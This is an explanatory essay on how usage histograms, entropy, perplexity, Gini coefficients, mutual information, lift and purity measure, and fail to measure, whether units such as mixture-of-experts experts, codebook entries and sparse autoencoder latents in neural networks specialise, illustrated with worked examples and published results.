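# Usage statistics and activation clustering as evidence that units in neural networks specialise

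## What does it mean for part of a network to be used, and to specialise?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. Training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the network's error. Nobody decides in advance what each part of a layer will do, so a researcher who wants to know has to measure it after training.

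Many papers report two measurements that are easy to make. One is a count of how often each part of the network is used over a set of inputs. The other is a plot of the numbers the parts produce, with similar cases placed close together so that groups appear as clusters. Researchers often take these as signs that the parts have specialised, meaning that they have come to do different jobs.

### Four kinds of unit

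A *unit* is any learned part of a network that an input can switch on, and its *activation* is its value for a given input. Neurons, codebook entries, sparse autoencoder latents and experts are all units, but "on" means something different for each.

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. If the function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the neuron is active when its activation is above zero. Many language models use smoother functions whose output is almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a cutoff for calling a neuron active. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), a study of small networks, treats a neuron as active when the absolute value of its activation exceeds 0.0001 on one task and 0.0000001 on another.

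A codebook is a fixed-size list of learned vectors. The network replaces each incoming vector with the nearest entry in the list, so exactly one entry is on for each input and no cutoff is needed.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a vector z, which can be much longer and is mostly zeros, and a decoder rebuilds x from z. Training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction. The zeros come either from a penalty on the size of z or from a "TopK" rule that keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z is a *latent*, and it is on when it is not zero. To interpret a latent, researchers usually have a language model compare texts on which its activation is high with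 texts on which it is low.

An expert is a much bigger unit. Each expert is one of several subnetworks in a mixture-of-experts layer, and a router chooses a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) describes the standard procedure. The router computes one score per expert, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities. These experts are "on" for that token, and the layer's output is the sum of their outputs, each multiplied by its probability. Most such models have between 8 and 128 experts per layer. *DOT-MoE* (Bamba, Chavan and colleagues, 2026) uses slightly more, splitting each layer of an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-7B, into 148 experts of 128 neurons each, with 37 on per token.

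### Making a usage histogram

Suppose a layer has four experts and the router picks two for each token. The researcher first chooses a dataset, say 1,000 tokens of news text. This choice affects the result, since an expert that runs mainly on program code will look idle on news. Next, the researcher runs the network over the dataset and records which units were on for each token. An expert or codebook entry counts as on when it is selected, and a neuron counts as on when its activation exceeds the cutoff. The researcher then counts the tokens for which each expert was on, which might give 700, 500, 500 and 300.

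The last step is to normalise the counts. Dividing them by the number of tokens gives each unit's *usage*, the share of inputs on which it is on, which here is 70, 50, 50 and 30 per cent. Dividing them by the total number of selections, here 2,000, gives 35, 25, 25 and 15 per cent. The chart has the same shape either way, but anyone comparing two papers needs to know which divisor each used.

Part of the result is fixed before the network learns anything. If every input switches on exactly k of m units, mean usage is k/m. For the 148 experts of Bamba and colleagues that is 25 per cent, and no training could change it. The same holds for clusters: *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares SAE latents with groups from k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of m centres, and notes that the groups' shares sum to one and average 1/m. Only the spread around such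 a mean can carry information. (Neurons with a cutoff are different, because any number of them can be on at once.)

A logarithmic axis can hide unused units. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* plots the usage of SAE latents on a logarithmic scale, which is sensible for rates that span several orders of magnitude. But zero has no logarithm, so the plot omits every latent that never activated, as its caption acknowledges, and readers can't use such a chart to check that all latents are in use.

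### Selectivity, coherence and functional specialisation

A usage count pools all inputs, so it does not record which ones switched a unit on. In one sense, specialisation is a claim about which inputs do so, but writers use the word in at least three senses.

*Selectivity* is the degree to which a unit responds to some inputs more than to others. Researchers measure it by splitting the dataset into classes and comparing the unit's usage across them. *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026) reports selectivity separately from overall usage. Routing evened out across the experts during training, but a chart of usage by image class showed most experts strongly tied to one or two classes. *Expertise need not monopolize* (2025) also reports selectivity, in a robot-control model where one expert's share of tokens rose when the robot positioned its gripper over a target and let go.

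*Coherence* is the degree to which the inputs that switch a unit on share one nameable property. A unit can be selective without being coherent. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Most photographs show neither, so the neuron is quite selective, but no ordinary word covers both.

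Coherence depends on who describes the unit. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes an expert, in a model of simple drawings, that specialises in "faces and cats". These can be counted as two categories or as one, "round outline with eyes in it". I know of no rule that settles which descriptions are allowed, and an inventive enough description can make almost any unit look coherent.

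*Functional specialisation* means that the network depends on a unit much more for one kind of input or task than for others. The direct way to test this is ablation, which means switching the unit off and measuring what the network then does worse. A neuron that is active only for Korean text is perfectly coherent, but if its outgoing weights are all zero, it is not functionally specialised. Deleting it would not change the network's output for any input, including Korean text, because no later layer receives its activation.

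That neuron is hypothetical, but the drawing experiment may show a milder version of the gap. *Exploring Expert Specialization* found finer divisions with 23 experts than with 5, such as pencils at different angles and cats in different drawing styles, but the 23-expert model still did not outperform one with 7.

### More features than units

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as a language, a word class or an edge. SAE papers often use the word for the latent itself. Peng and colleagues, for example, call the latent a "feature" and the property a "concept". Under that convention, "every latent corresponds to a feature" is true by definition, so it helps to distinguish the two. Features in the property sense are also hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and worked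 with the idea that a feature is any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with its own neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular.

A *polysemantic* unit responds to several unrelated features, as the cat-and-car neuron does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, stresses that this is not necessarily a failure of training. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer can represent more features than it has units by giving the features slightly overlapping directions.

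Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

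Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also produces a false reading of cos 72°, about 0.31, along each neighbour's direction. These false readings do little harm if features rarely occur together and a later step filters out small values. A neuron aligned with one of the five directions would give a positive reading for three of the five features, its own and its two neighbours'. It would therefore be polysemantic even though the network has stored every feature in an orderly way.

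These were tiny networks trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. There are signs that some of it does. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features.

Lasy and colleagues argue that the same thing happens to experts. For each expert in the model gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 SAE latents that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted the latents' written descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with one coherent subject should have all 20 in one cluster. On average the 20 fell into 11.3 clusters, and in a second model, OLMoE-1B-7B, into 10.8. Random assignment would give about 16.6. The experts are selective enough for latents to predict their use, and somewhat more coherent than chance, but far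 from having a single subject each. The figure for chance assumes clusters of equal size, and unequal ones would lower it, so the true margin over chance may be smaller.

### Equal usage as a design goal

Researchers worried about unused units long before they had language models. In *competitive learning*, an older method for sorting inputs without labels, each unit has a weight vector. The unit whose vector is closest to the input wins, and only the winner's vector moves towards that input. A unit whose vector starts far from all the data never wins, so its vector never moves. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) calls these "dead units".

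In 1988 DeSieno, in *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning*, proposed a remedy. He credits Rumelhart and Zipser with having noticed the problem in 1985 and with two earlier fixes: let the losers move a little as well, or give each unit a threshold that rises when it wins and falls when it loses. His own rule keeps a running estimate p of the share of contests each unit wins. With N units, it computes a bias

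b = C(1/N − p)

and subtracts b from the unit's squared distance to the input before choosing which unit to move. A unit that wins less than its fair share, 1/N, gets a head start, and a unit that wins too often gets a handicap. The constant C sets the strength of the correction.

DeSieno tested the rule on 15 units with C at 10, which gives a unit a bias of 10/15, or 0.67, when its running share drops to zero. His inputs lay between 0 and 1 and all units started at 0.5, so no input was more than 0.25 from the starting point in squared distance. An idle unit was therefore certain to beat any unit already at its fair share. Under the ordinary rule at one learning rate, the units were still badly distributed after 32,000 steps, whereas with the conscience they won about equally often after 3,200. At other learning rates, several units under the ordinary rule never won during the run.

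Each input in that main test was a single number, the product of two random numbers, and values became steadily less common from 0 towards 1. The data contained no categories. Fifteen units still came to share the inputs almost equally, each winning on its own interval, with the boundaries falling wherever they made the shares equal.

DeSieno had good reason to want units to win equally often, because the identity of the winner then carries as much information as a choice among N units can. But units can each win an equal share without being distinct from one another. *Competitive learning to generate sparse representations for associative memory* (2023), which adopts his rule, points out that several groups of units receiving the same input will learn nearly the same thing, so all but one of the groups are redundant.

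### From equal usage to specialisation

Most modern routers train under a load-balancing rule with the same aim, and meeting that aim is now also cited as evidence of specialisation. The argument is that all the units in a layer are used and their activations form clusters, so each unit must have specialised in a distinct feature.

Few papers state this so directly, but Bamba and colleagues come close in an appendix on "Expert Specialization and Utilization". They plotted the outputs of the experts in one layer using t-SNE, a method that maps long vectors to points in two dimensions and places similar ones near each other, and coloured each point by the expert that produced it. The colours formed separate clumps, from which they concluded that the experts specialise in distinct types of input. However, the points are labelled only by expert, so the plot does not show which types of input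 each expert handled. The appendix also reports that routing was well balanced across most layers, in a model trained with a load-balancing term. Bamba and colleagues offer this balance as a sign that routing had not severely collapsed onto a few experts, and their main results are benchmark scores that do not depend on either analysis.

*What Gets Activated* (2026) distinguishes "domain" experts from "driver" experts, whose activation has a strong causal effect on the output. This distinction is close to the one between selectivity and functional specialisation. The paper then presents a clustered t-SNE map, on which the driver experts occupy a compact region, as part of its "strong evidence" that experts are functionally specialised.

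Other researchers start from the opposite premise. *Uni-NTFM* (2025), which describes a model of brain recordings, reports that in the model's deep layers some experts handled most of the input while others stayed inactive. It takes this unevenness as a sign that the router had learned to send particular signals to particular experts, and supports that reading with a separate chart of which experts received signals from which brain regions.

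## What can a usage histogram show by itself?

If even and uneven usage can both be signs of specialisation, we need to know what each kind of histogram rules out. A large layer's histogram has hundreds or thousands of bars, so papers usually summarise it with one or more of four numbers: the share of units used, the entropy, the perplexity and the Gini coefficient.

### Four summaries of a histogram

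All four start from the histogram scaled so that its bars sum to one. Let p₁, …, pₘ be the shares of all selections that go to each of m units. The *share of units used* is the fraction of units whose bar is above zero. A unit counts if it is selected even once in the dataset, so this fraction tends to rise as the dataset grows.

*Entropy* measures how hard it is to guess which unit an input will select. Writing K for the selected unit,

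H(K) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy is 0 when every selection goes to one unit and log m when selections are spread equally over all m units. Base-2 logarithms give the entropy in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

*Perplexity*, exp H(K) with the entropy in nats, converts the entropy into a number of units. Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026), in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, interpret it as the effective number of active codebook entries. A perplexity of 30 means that usage is as spread out as if 30 units were selected equally often and the rest were never selected.

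The *Gini coefficient* comes from the study of income inequality. Sort the units from least to most used, and plot the running total of selections against the running total of units. The result is a Lorenz curve, which is a straight diagonal when usage is equal and sags below it otherwise. The Gini coefficient is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. With p₍₁₎ as the smallest share and p₍ₘ₎ as the largest,

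G = (1/m) Σ (2i − m − 1) p₍ᵢ₎

It is 0 for equal usage and 1 − 1/m when one unit takes everything.

The four experts in the earlier example received 35, 25, 25 and 15 per cent of selections. The share used is 100 per cent, the entropy is 1.94 bits out of a possible 2, the perplexity is 3.84 out of a possible 4, and the Gini coefficient is 0.15.

### When the summaries disagree

Researchers mostly use these numbers to detect *codebook collapse*, in which a few entries receive nearly all the inputs and the rest are rarely used. Collapse tends to sustain itself for the same reason dead units stay dead in competitive learning.

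The share used is a poor detector on its own, for reasons that Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, illustrate with a toy experiment. They scattered data points evenly over one disc and codebook entries evenly over another, then assigned each point to its nearest entry. With the discs far apart, 2 per cent of the entries were in use and the perplexity was 3.8. With the discs aligned, the figures were 100 per cent and 344.9. (The experiment first appeared in Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching*. Anyone reusing the formulas should take them from the later paper, because the earlier one prints the share used with the number of inputs as its divisor, where the number of entries belongs.)

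The share of entries in use and the perplexity can rank codebooks differently when the data and the entries fill discs that share a centre but differ in size. In one case the entries lay in a smaller disc inside the data, and 93.3 per cent of them were in use, with a perplexity of only 63.2. Nearly every entry was nearest to some point, but the entries at the rim of the small disc were nearest to all the data in the surrounding ring. In another case the entries spread beyond the data. Only 61.3 per cent were in use, since the outermost were never nearest to any point, but the perplexity was 199.7. The first codebook therefore looks healthier by the share in use, although the second has about three times the perplexity.

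Neither measure tracks how well the entries fit the data. Fang and colleagues also report the quantisation error, the mean squared distance from a point to its entry. The codebook with 61.3 per cent of its entries in use had an error of 0.07. Another codebook did better on both measures, with 99.8 per cent in use and a perplexity of 250.5, but had a higher error of 0.10.

The same disagreement between measures appears in a working system. *Decoupled Residual Quantization for Robust Semantic IDs in Recommendation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of giving more than 15 million short videos a three-part code, with a codebook of 4,096 entries for each part. In the codebook for the last part, two of the methods used almost the same number of entries, 3,377 and 3,371, but the second used them less evenly. Its perplexity was 1,912, compared with 2,816 for the first, and its Gini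 coefficient was 0.64, compared with 0.45.

The Gini coefficient can also mislead, as the same comparison shows. One method used only 512 entries for the first part of the code, with a perplexity of 481, so the videos were spread almost evenly across the active entries. Its Gini coefficient was still 0.899, close to the maximum, because the 3,584 idle entries count as zeros. Without them, the coefficient for the same codebook is about 0.19. A Gini coefficient is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reports whether it includes dead units.

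A histogram is still a sound way to diagnose collapse, because units that no input selects are wasted capacity. Reyhanian and Wiskott trained image autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and rebuild it, and replaced any codebook entry that received too few assignments over ten batches with an average of recent encoder outputs. Perplexity rose and reconstruction error fell. But the replacement also moves entries to where the data lie, which would lower the error in any case, so it may have improved usage and reconstruction separately.

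### Entropy is a ceiling on specialisation

Suppose every input belongs to one class of some feature, such as its language, and call that class Y. The *mutual information* between K and Y measures how much knowing the class helps in guessing the unit:

I(K;Y) = Σ p(k,y) log [ p(k,y) / (p(k) p(y)) ]

Here p(k,y) is the share of inputs that belong to class y and select unit k. It equals p(y) p(k|y), where p(k|y) is the unit's usage within the class, so the fraction inside the logarithm simplifies to p(k|y) / p(k). That is the unit's usage on one class divided by its usage on all inputs, a ratio known as *lift*. Mutual information is thus the average logarithm of the lift. Splitting the logarithm of the ratio into a difference gives

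I(K;Y) = H(K) − H(K|Y)

where H(K|Y) is the entropy of usage within each class, averaged over the classes in proportion to how common they are.

The histogram determines the first term, H(K), but not the second, H(K|Y). The second term can range from 0, when each class uses a single unit, to H(K), when every class uses the units in the same proportions. The mutual information therefore lies between 0 and H(K). It can be 0 for any histogram, because assigning inputs to units at random in the right proportions would reproduce that histogram.

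An example with four classes and four units is enough to show how wide the range is. At first, the classes are equally common and each input selects one unit.

| Class shares | How inputs reach units | Usage of the four units | H(K), bits | Average entropy within a class, bits | I(K;Y), bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | One unit per class | 25, 25, 25, 25% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Equal | Two classes share two units, and the other two classes share the other two | 25, 25, 25, 25% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
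| Equal | At random | 25, 25, 25, 25% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | One unit per class | 50, 25, 12.5, 12.5% | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | At random, in the same proportions | 50, 25, 12.5, 12.5% | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |

In the sharing arrangement, an input from either of two classes goes to one of the same two units with equal probability. Knowing the class narrows four possible units to two, which reduces the uncertainty about the unit from two bits to one. All three arrangements with equal classes produce the same flat histogram, so a researcher who saw only the histogram could not tell perfect specialisation from none.

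A usage histogram cannot by itself show that units specialise by class, even when the classes differ in size. Suppose four classes make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the data. Using one unit per class gives a histogram with those proportions, but so does choosing units at random with those probabilities, in which case the choice of unit carries no information about the class.

The ceiling does support negative conclusions. A layer with a perplexity of 2 has an entropy of 1 bit, so its choice of unit cannot separate four equally common classes, whatever the units respond to. A single unit's lift cannot exceed one divided by its overall usage, because its usage within a class cannot exceed 100 per cent. In the 148-expert version of Qwen2.5-7B, an expert with the mean usage of 25 per cent can be at most four times as common on any one class as it is overall. An expert that runs on half of all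 tokens can have a lift of at most two. A unit that is never on has not specialised in anything in the dataset.

### Flat usage can come from the training rule

Load balancing pushes a layer towards the top of this range of entropies without regard to the second term. Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, use a typical penalty. During training they average the router's weights over a batch of inputs to get a usage uᵢ for each of M experts, and add to the loss

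λ (Σ uᵢ² − 1/M) / (1 − 1/M)

with λ set to 0.2. The penalty is zero when all experts have equal usage and reaches λ when one expert has everything. (They derive it from *Gini impurity*, one minus the sum of squared shares, which is a different quantity from the Gini coefficient.)

The formula contains no term for what the inputs are. The three flat arrangements in the table all have a penalty of zero, so the penalty does not favour one unit per class over random assignment. If the experts do divide the inputs sensibly, the rest of the loss must have caused this. A flat histogram from such a model mainly shows that the penalty worked, which is not guaranteed. Veselý and Jitaru found usage well short of even on new images from two datasets. They suggest that the balance may not have carried over from the training images, or that the penalty was too weak relative to the main loss.

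Balancing can raise the usage entropy while lowering specialisation. Suppose the classes again have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, but each of the four units must handle a quarter of the inputs. The largest class must spread over at least two units, and the best arrangement puts the two smallest classes in one unit. The usage entropy rises from 1.75 to 2 bits, but the average entropy within a class rises from 0 to 0.5 bits, so the mutual information falls from 1.75 to 1.5 bits. Experiments are needed to determine how much this constraint affects real experts.

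Codebook training also uses forms of load balancing. In *DES-JEPA*, Math, Forstenhäusler and Anagnostopoulos (2026) built a shared codebook for event logs, such as a car's fault messages or a hospital patient's laboratory tests. They report that a plain codebook would collapse to about 10 of its 768 entries, so they directly reward high perplexity during training and revive entries whose usage has stayed too low for too long. The final perplexity was about 500.

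Math and colleagues then tried to recover the original event from its code. On six families of synthetic data, the recovered event was right only 2.5 to 12.7 per cent of the time, and they caution that high perplexity shows broad use of the codebook, not that each code is decodable. The low accuracy does not prove that the codes are meaningless. Each code describes a window of two events, and up to 300 kinds of event share the codes, so some confusion is inevitable. But the perplexity of 500 could have come from codes that identified events well or from codes that identified them badly. The codes were not divided among the families either. Each family used between 601 and 716 of the 768 entries, so any two families had at least 434 in common.

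In the video comparison, too, the method with the most even usage did not do best at everything. It revived dead entries during training, and all 4,096 entries were in use in both codebooks for which Wang and colleagues report usage. In a search for related videos, vectors rebuilt from its codes kept 66 per cent of the original vectors' hit rate in the top 20 results. Another method used its last codebook much less evenly, with a perplexity of only 2,131, but kept 99.99 per cent. The gap is large, although the data come from one company's private dataset and the two methods differ in more than their usage.

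### Skewed usage can come from the data

A histogram can also be uneven because some kinds of input are much more common than others. Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, studies AION-1, a model that cuts each telescope image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels and replaces each patch with one of 4,375 codes. These codes are points on a fixed grid, whereas the entries of most codebooks are learned. Most of a telescope image is empty sky, and a single "empty" code dominates the raw histogram.

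Over all patches the perplexity was about 7, which looks like near-total collapse. Much of this apparent concentration on a few codes came from patches that show only sky. When Kendiukhov separated these from the patches that overlap a galaxy, the sky patches had a perplexity of 5.2 and the galaxy patches 28.2. The sky patches still used a larger share of the codes (356 different codes, compared with 237 for the galaxy patches), because they are so numerous that a rare code has many more chances to appear at least once.

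Even after the data were split, the model used few of its image codes. The perplexity for galaxy patches was only 28.2, compared with 4,375 available codes, so by the ceiling derived above, the code for a galaxy patch can carry at most 4.8 bits of information. The model's codebook for spectra, by comparison, had all 1,024 codes in use and a perplexity of 934. The skew in the image histogram therefore had two causes, a majority of dull inputs and a shortage of distinct codes, which the pooled histogram could not separate.

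The histogram could not show what the codes stood for, so Kendiukhov placed each of the 40 most-used codes in the centre of real images, decoded the result and measured what changed. These 40 codes accounted for 93.3 per cent of galaxy patches and differed almost entirely in brightness, with colour and fine structure mostly changing along with it. The 40 tallest bars are therefore steps on one brightness scale rather than 40 separate features. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher and covers one model, but its measurements here are simple counts and decodings that others could repeat with the public weights.

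### Entropy per input and entropy over the dataset

Some networks activate units by degrees, giving each a weight so that the weights for one input sum to one. The entropy of the weights for a single input, averaged over inputs, is low when each input mainly activates one unit. The entropy of the average weights over the whole dataset is the usage entropy from before. When the first is low and the second is high, each input mainly activates one unit, and that unit varies across inputs. This looks much more like specialisation than a flat histogram alone does.

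Ravichandran, Lansner and Herman (2024), in *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity*, report both numbers for a network modelled on the cortex. Its units, called minicolumns, compete in groups of 100, and the activations in each group sum to one. The network learns without class labels, using a Hebbian rule that strengthens connections between units that are active together. The maximum entropy for a group is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

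On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the entropy was 0.250 nats per input and 4.416 nats over the dataset. Each image therefore spread its activation over the equivalent of 1.3 minicolumns, while the dataset as a whole used the equivalent of 83. Fixed uniform weights would also give flat usage, but their entropy per input would be 4.60 nats, so the low per-input entropy rules out this trivial explanation.

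Ravichandran and colleagues also measured whether the resulting activation patterns followed the classes. They divided the average similarity between patterns from the same class by the average over all pairs, so a ratio of 1 means no relation to class.

| Dataset | Entropy per input, nats | Entropy over the dataset, nats | Equivalent number of equally used units, out of 100 | Class-similarity ratio, raw images | Class-similarity ratio, learned patterns |
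|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.250 | 4.416 | 83 | 1.37 | 3.33 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.646 | 3.770 | 43 | 1.28 | 2.90 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.354 | 3.418 | 31 | 1.04 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 0.570 | 3.842 | 47 | 1.05 | 1.28 |

The paper describes usage as close to uniform on all the datasets. That is fair for MNIST but generous for SVHN, where the entropy is 3.418 nats out of a maximum of 4.60. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 31, equivalent to using only 31 of the 100 units equally. Because entropy is logarithmic, it makes usage look more even than it is.

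CIFAR-10 has slightly better entropies than Fashion-MNIST, lower per input and higher over the dataset. Yet its class-similarity ratio is 1.28, compared with 2.90 for Fashion-MNIST, and barely above the 1.05 of the raw CIFAR-10 photographs. The minicolumns divided both datasets about equally sharply, but the division had much to do with class only in Fashion-MNIST. They may have divided the CIFAR-10 photographs by something else, such as local colour or texture, which the class labels would not reflect.

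Veselý and Jitaru make the same pair of measurements on small mixtures of 2 to 32 experts, under the names *local usage* and *global usage*. They rescale perplexity to run from 0 to 100 per cent:

usage = (perplexity − 1) / (M − 1)

Local usage applies this to the weights for each input and then averages the results, while global usage applies it to the average weights. One model in their experiments has no router and gives every expert the same weight on every input. It scores 100 per cent on both measures, so its histogram is perfectly flat even though it does not divide the inputs among the experts. It performed worse than learned routing on all four of their tasks.

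The opposite pattern did not guarantee success either. When several routers combined their proposals by a geometric mean, the weights concentrated on very few experts per input, close to a single one on two of the tasks, while usage across the dataset stayed broad. By the two entropies, this is a sign of specialisation. Yet an arithmetic mean, which spread the weights over more experts per input, gave better results on three of the four tasks, by about 12 per cent on one and 2 per cent on the other two.

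The formula for mutual information explains what the pair can and cannot detect. Replace the class Y with X, the identity of the individual input. Then

I(K;X) = H(K) − H(K|X)

which is the entropy over the dataset minus the entropy per input. The pair measures how much the choice of unit depends on which input came in. It does not measure whether inputs that share a unit have anything in common. For a codebook, or a router that picks one expert, the choice is fixed once the input is known, so H(K|X) is zero and the pair contains nothing beyond the usage histogram.

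An arbitrary rule can therefore get a perfect score. For example, a rule could add up the pixel values of a digit image, divide by four, and send the image to one of four units according to the remainder. Each image goes to exactly one unit, so the entropy per input is 0. The remainders occur about equally often, so the entropy over the dataset is close to 2 bits. But images of the same digit are scattered across all four units, and the unit carries almost no information about the digit. Some mixture-of-experts models use a similarly arbitrary rule and route tokens by a fixed hash.

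We need labeled inputs to tell this rule apart from a useful one, and the result depends on which features we label. A unit that has zero mutual information with the digit may still carry a lot of information about the slant of the handwriting or the thickness of the pen.

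## How are units matched to the features they respond to?

Labelling the inputs by class turns a usage histogram into a table. Each row is a class, each column is a unit, and each cell counts the inputs of that class for which the unit was on. The table below uses invented counts for 10,000 frames (short slices) of recorded speech. Each frame selects one codebook entry.

| Sound in the frame | Unit A | Unit B | All other units | Total |
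|---|---|---|---|---|
| "s" as in "sun" | 90 | 900 | 1,010 | 2,000 |
| "zh" as in "measure" | 0 | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Anything else | 10 | 4,005 | 3,885 | 7,900 |
| Total | 100 | 5,000 | 4,900 | 10,000 |

Dividing a cell by its column total gives P(class | unit), the share of the unit's inputs that belong to the class. Dividing it by its row total gives P(unit | class), the share of the class that switches the unit on. For unit A and "s", these are 90 per cent and 4.5 per cent. Unit A looks like a dedicated detector of "s" by the first measure but almost irrelevant to "s" by the second, because other units respond to most "s" frames. For unit B and "zh", the figures are 1.9 per cent and 95 per cent. Unit B is on for nearly every "zh" frame, but also for half of all frames.

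Lift takes account of these base rates, and it comes out the same from either direction:

lift = P(class | unit) / P(class) = P(unit | class) / P(unit)

The lift is 90/20, or 4.5, for unit A and "s", and 1.9/1, or 1.9, for unit B and "zh". A weakness of lift is that it doesn't account for the amount of data. A unit that came on only once, for a "zh", would have a lift of 100.

The *purity* of a unit is its largest P(class | unit). Unit A has a purity of 90 per cent. Unit B's purity is 80 per cent, for the class "anything else", but that class makes up 79 per cent of all frames, so unit B would have about the same purity if it were selected at random.

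*Normalised mutual information* summarises the table in one number. It is the mutual information I(K;Y) divided by an entropy, so it ranges from 0 to 1. Dividing by the entropy of the classes gives the fraction of uncertainty about the class that knowing the unit removes. Some papers divide by a different entropy, and their values are not comparable with those normalised by class entropy.

### Speech codebooks

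Such tables were used early on for speech, because people had already labelled recordings sound by sound. *wav2vec 2.0* (2020) describes a model that learns from unlabelled speech using a codebook. The paper charts P(phoneme | entry) on TIMIT, a set of recordings with hand-marked phonemes, which are the distinct sounds of a language (English has about 40). Many entries appeared to specialise in particular phonemes. *A Comparison of Discrete Latent Variable Models for Speech Representation Learning* (2020) did the same for an earlier model, vq-wav2vec, using about 563,000 codes from the TIMIT training data. Many of that model's entries were associated with vowels and many with silence.

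Silence made up 22 per cent of the data in the wav2vec 2.0 chart, so an entry selected at random, regardless of the sound, would show P(silence | entry) of 22 per cent. An entry that showed 22 per cent for a phoneme with a base rate of 1 per cent would have a lift of 22, but its cell would have the same colour on the chart.

*HuBERT* (2021), which describes another speech model, measured purity in both directions between units and phonemes. *Phone purity* takes each unit's largest P(phoneme | unit) and averages it over frames. *Cluster purity* takes each phoneme's largest P(unit | phoneme) and averages that. The two can differ widely. *Improving Spoken Language Modeling with Phoneme Classification* (2024) sorted the output of a speech model's eleventh layer into 500 clusters and found a phone purity of 0.685, a cluster purity of 0.093 and a normalised mutual information of 0.669.

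Cluster purity is low mostly because there are 500 units for about 40 phonemes. Even if every unit in the codebook responded to a single phoneme, and the phonemes shared the units equally, each phoneme would have 12.5 units and cluster purity would be only 0.08. Fine-tuning the model to classify phonemes raised phone purity to 0.858 but cluster purity only to 0.131.

Phone purity has the opposite bias. Splitting a unit in two never lowers purity, and a codebook with a separate unit for every frame would score the maximum of 1 without having learned anything. *Self-supervised Fine-tuning for Improved Content Representations by Speaker-invariant Clustering* (2023) found that a larger codebook helped make each code more specific to one phoneme. Some of that improvement would come from the extra codes alone, so purities are only comparable between codebooks of the same size.

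### Image experts, by class and by form

The class-by-expert charts in *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* cover eight experts and the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The classes are all the same size and usage was nearly equal, so P(class | expert) and P(expert | class) are almost proportional and can't give opposite impressions. Nearly equal usage also limits how narrow an expert can be. Each class is only a tenth of the images, so an expert that receives an eighth of the routing must serve more than one class. Most experts favoured one or two classes, which is close to the narrowest division possible, and one or two experts served a wider range.

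This selectivity made little difference to accuracy. The version that ran two experts per image scored 88.16 per cent on validation images, and an ordinary network of similar size scored 87.86 per cent. The paper later describes effective specialisation in this setting as "limited". The experts' position may explain why they were used selectively with so little effect on accuracy. They sit at the end of the network and receive 512 numbers from a shared image processor, and those numbers already largely separate the classes. The router can easily use them to send different classes to different experts, whether or not the experts then process them differently.

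The sketch-drawing model, with its expert for faces and cats, divided its inputs less neatly by class. It was trained on 350,000 drawings of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils, and each expert reconstructed the images it received. *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts* compared a router that learned its own division with one that followed the five class labels. The learned router, with seven experts, gave a reconstruction error of about 15.7, compared with 16.6 for the label-based router with five. Part of that gap may come from the two extra experts.

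It makes sense for a router to group drawings by form because similar drawings are easier to redraw, and a face-like cat has more in common with a face than with a full-length cat. A single expert had an error of 24.0 when trained on drawings from all five classes, but an average error of 18.4 when trained on the same number of drawings from one class.

The paper also argues that the experts' division is more natural than the labels, because a simple linear classifier could predict the expert from the model's internal representation 93.4 per cent of the time but the label only 85.1 per cent. This comparison favours the experts because the router computes its choice from that same representation, which must therefore contain the information needed to predict the expert. It may not contain the information needed to predict the label of an ambiguous drawing.

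### The choice of labels decides the verdict

Suppose the expert for faces and cats receives equal numbers of each, all with round outlines. In a table of the five classes, it looks like a mixed unit, with a purity of 50 per cent and a lift of 2.5 for both cats and faces. If the same drawings were labelled by outline, its purity would be 100 per cent. A table of classes would also hide the differences between the experts that divided pencils by angle in the 23-expert version, because it would show only that they had a high purity for "pencil".

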